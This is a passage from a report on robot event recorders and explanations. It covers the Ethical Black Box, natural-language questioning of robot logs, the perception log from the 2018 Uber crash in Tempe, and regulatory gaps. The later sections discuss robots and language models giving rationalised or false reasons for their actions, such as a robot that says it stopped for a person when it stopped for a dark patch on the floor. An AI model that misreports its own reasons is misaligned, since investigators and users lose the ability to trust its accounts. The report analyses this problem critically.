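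Winfield and colleagues also suggest that the recorder could help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?" They acknowledge a conflict, because the robot would have to read its own recorder, which is supposed to have no effect on the robot. One solution might be to give the robot a separate copy of the data for conversation and leave the investigators' copy untouched. Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that the project had built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO.

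Kunze, Gunes and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, want investigators to be able to question a robot's record in ordinary language. *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering* describes an imagined accident in which a robot arm has injured someone. An investigator asks what the robot was doing between 10 and 11 on Monday, and the system answers that the robot was assembling something alone. The investigator asks whether it saw anyone, and the system answers that somebody entered the workspace at 10:29. It then reports unusual forces on the arm at 10:34.

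To produce such answers, the system matches the people, places and objects in the question to entries in a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts, and extracts the relevant part. A neural network designed for graphs processes these facts, and a language model writes the answer. The system also stores the conversation, so it can tell that "anyone in the workspace" refers to the same hour on Monday. CoBot's log search, described earlier, worked similarly for ordinary users, but it filled in templates instead of using a language model.

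The dialogue is hypothetical, and an investigator should not assume its answers are correct. "Somebody entered the workspace at 10:29" means only that a detector reported a person at that time. The person might have entered earlier, in a blind spot.

Kunze and colleagues describe faithfulness as an unsolved problem. They can extract the right facts from the record but can't guarantee that the language model will reason correctly from them. Even if it does, the recorded reason might be a rationalisation, so an investigator has to check the record as well as the answer.

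### What the log showed in Tempe

A fatal crash in 2018 shows how much investigators can learn from a perception log. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

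The log shows that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. In video from the car, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that there was little time to react, but the NTSB cautions that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appears in the video. The next table shows how the software labelled her from the time the sensors detected her.

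| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
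| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. The wrong labels did so much damage because, each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using the positions it had repeatedly measured as she crossed the road to predict her path. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because the company was worried about false alarms, and the software did not alert the operator during that second. By then the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards.

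The log also contains enough figures to estimate the effect of the lost history. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. When the label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was still roughly 50 metres away. If the software had predicted her path correctly then and braked at once, the car could probably have stopped in time.

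Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. The company then simulated the crash with the new software, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers already knew about, so the result is stronger evidence that they had fixed these faults than that the car was safe.

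More limited records would have left many of these questions unanswered. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules stored 8 to 15 seconds of data, mainly about the car itself. Records that followed the draft standard for the ethical black box would have been more useful than the modules' data if Uber had used the optional camera field, but the standard defines no field for the changing labels, which were the most revealing part of the log.

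This log records that the software labelled the woman a vehicle, but not what in the sensor data led to that label. The log alone also could not explain the crash. A camera inside the car showed that the operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. The NTSB also criticised Uber's oversight of its operators and its decision to switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests.

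### What the rules leave out

The table compares the abilities that roboticists want with the closest requirement for each.

| Ability | Closest requirement | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what the robot has concluded | Communicating planned actions (Machinery Regulation) | The conclusions behind the plan |
| Answering questions about what it saw | Answering users' questions at higher levels (IEEE 7001) | Questions unrelated to an action, and companies that don't adopt the standard |
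| Reporting doubt and blind spots | Stating accuracy and known risks in the instructions (AI Act) | Doubt about a particular object or place |
| Keeping a record of what it perceived | Logging events and safety-related decisions (both EU laws) | A fixed list of detections and scores, and access for users |
| Giving faithful explanations | Honest information relevant to the causes of an action (IEEE 7001) | A test of whether the stated reason affected the action |

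None of these provisions explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful. The word "honest" in the IEEE definition comes closest, because it rules out false or deceptive information, and a rationalisation gives false information about a cause. But according to *IEEE P7001*, an assessor only has to determine whether the required property is demonstrably present. A robot that always gives a sensible reason when asked might pass even if its reasons are rationalisations, since an assessor can't tell that from the answers alone.

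The Machinery Regulation has a similar gap. It requires a comprehensible reason, and the delivery robot that said it had stopped for a person, when it had stopped for a dark patch on the floor, would have met that requirement. If the false reason led to an injury, the manufacturer might be held responsible under the general safety requirements, but only after the explanation had misled someone.

Two arguments against a strict rule are that faithfulness is a matter of degree and that manufacturers might respond to heavy testing by building robots that say as little as possible. A more modest rule could require manufacturers to report how often a robot's actions change when testers remove or alter the reasons it gives. The Commission could consider such a rule when it writes the AI requirements for machinery, which must apply by August 2028.
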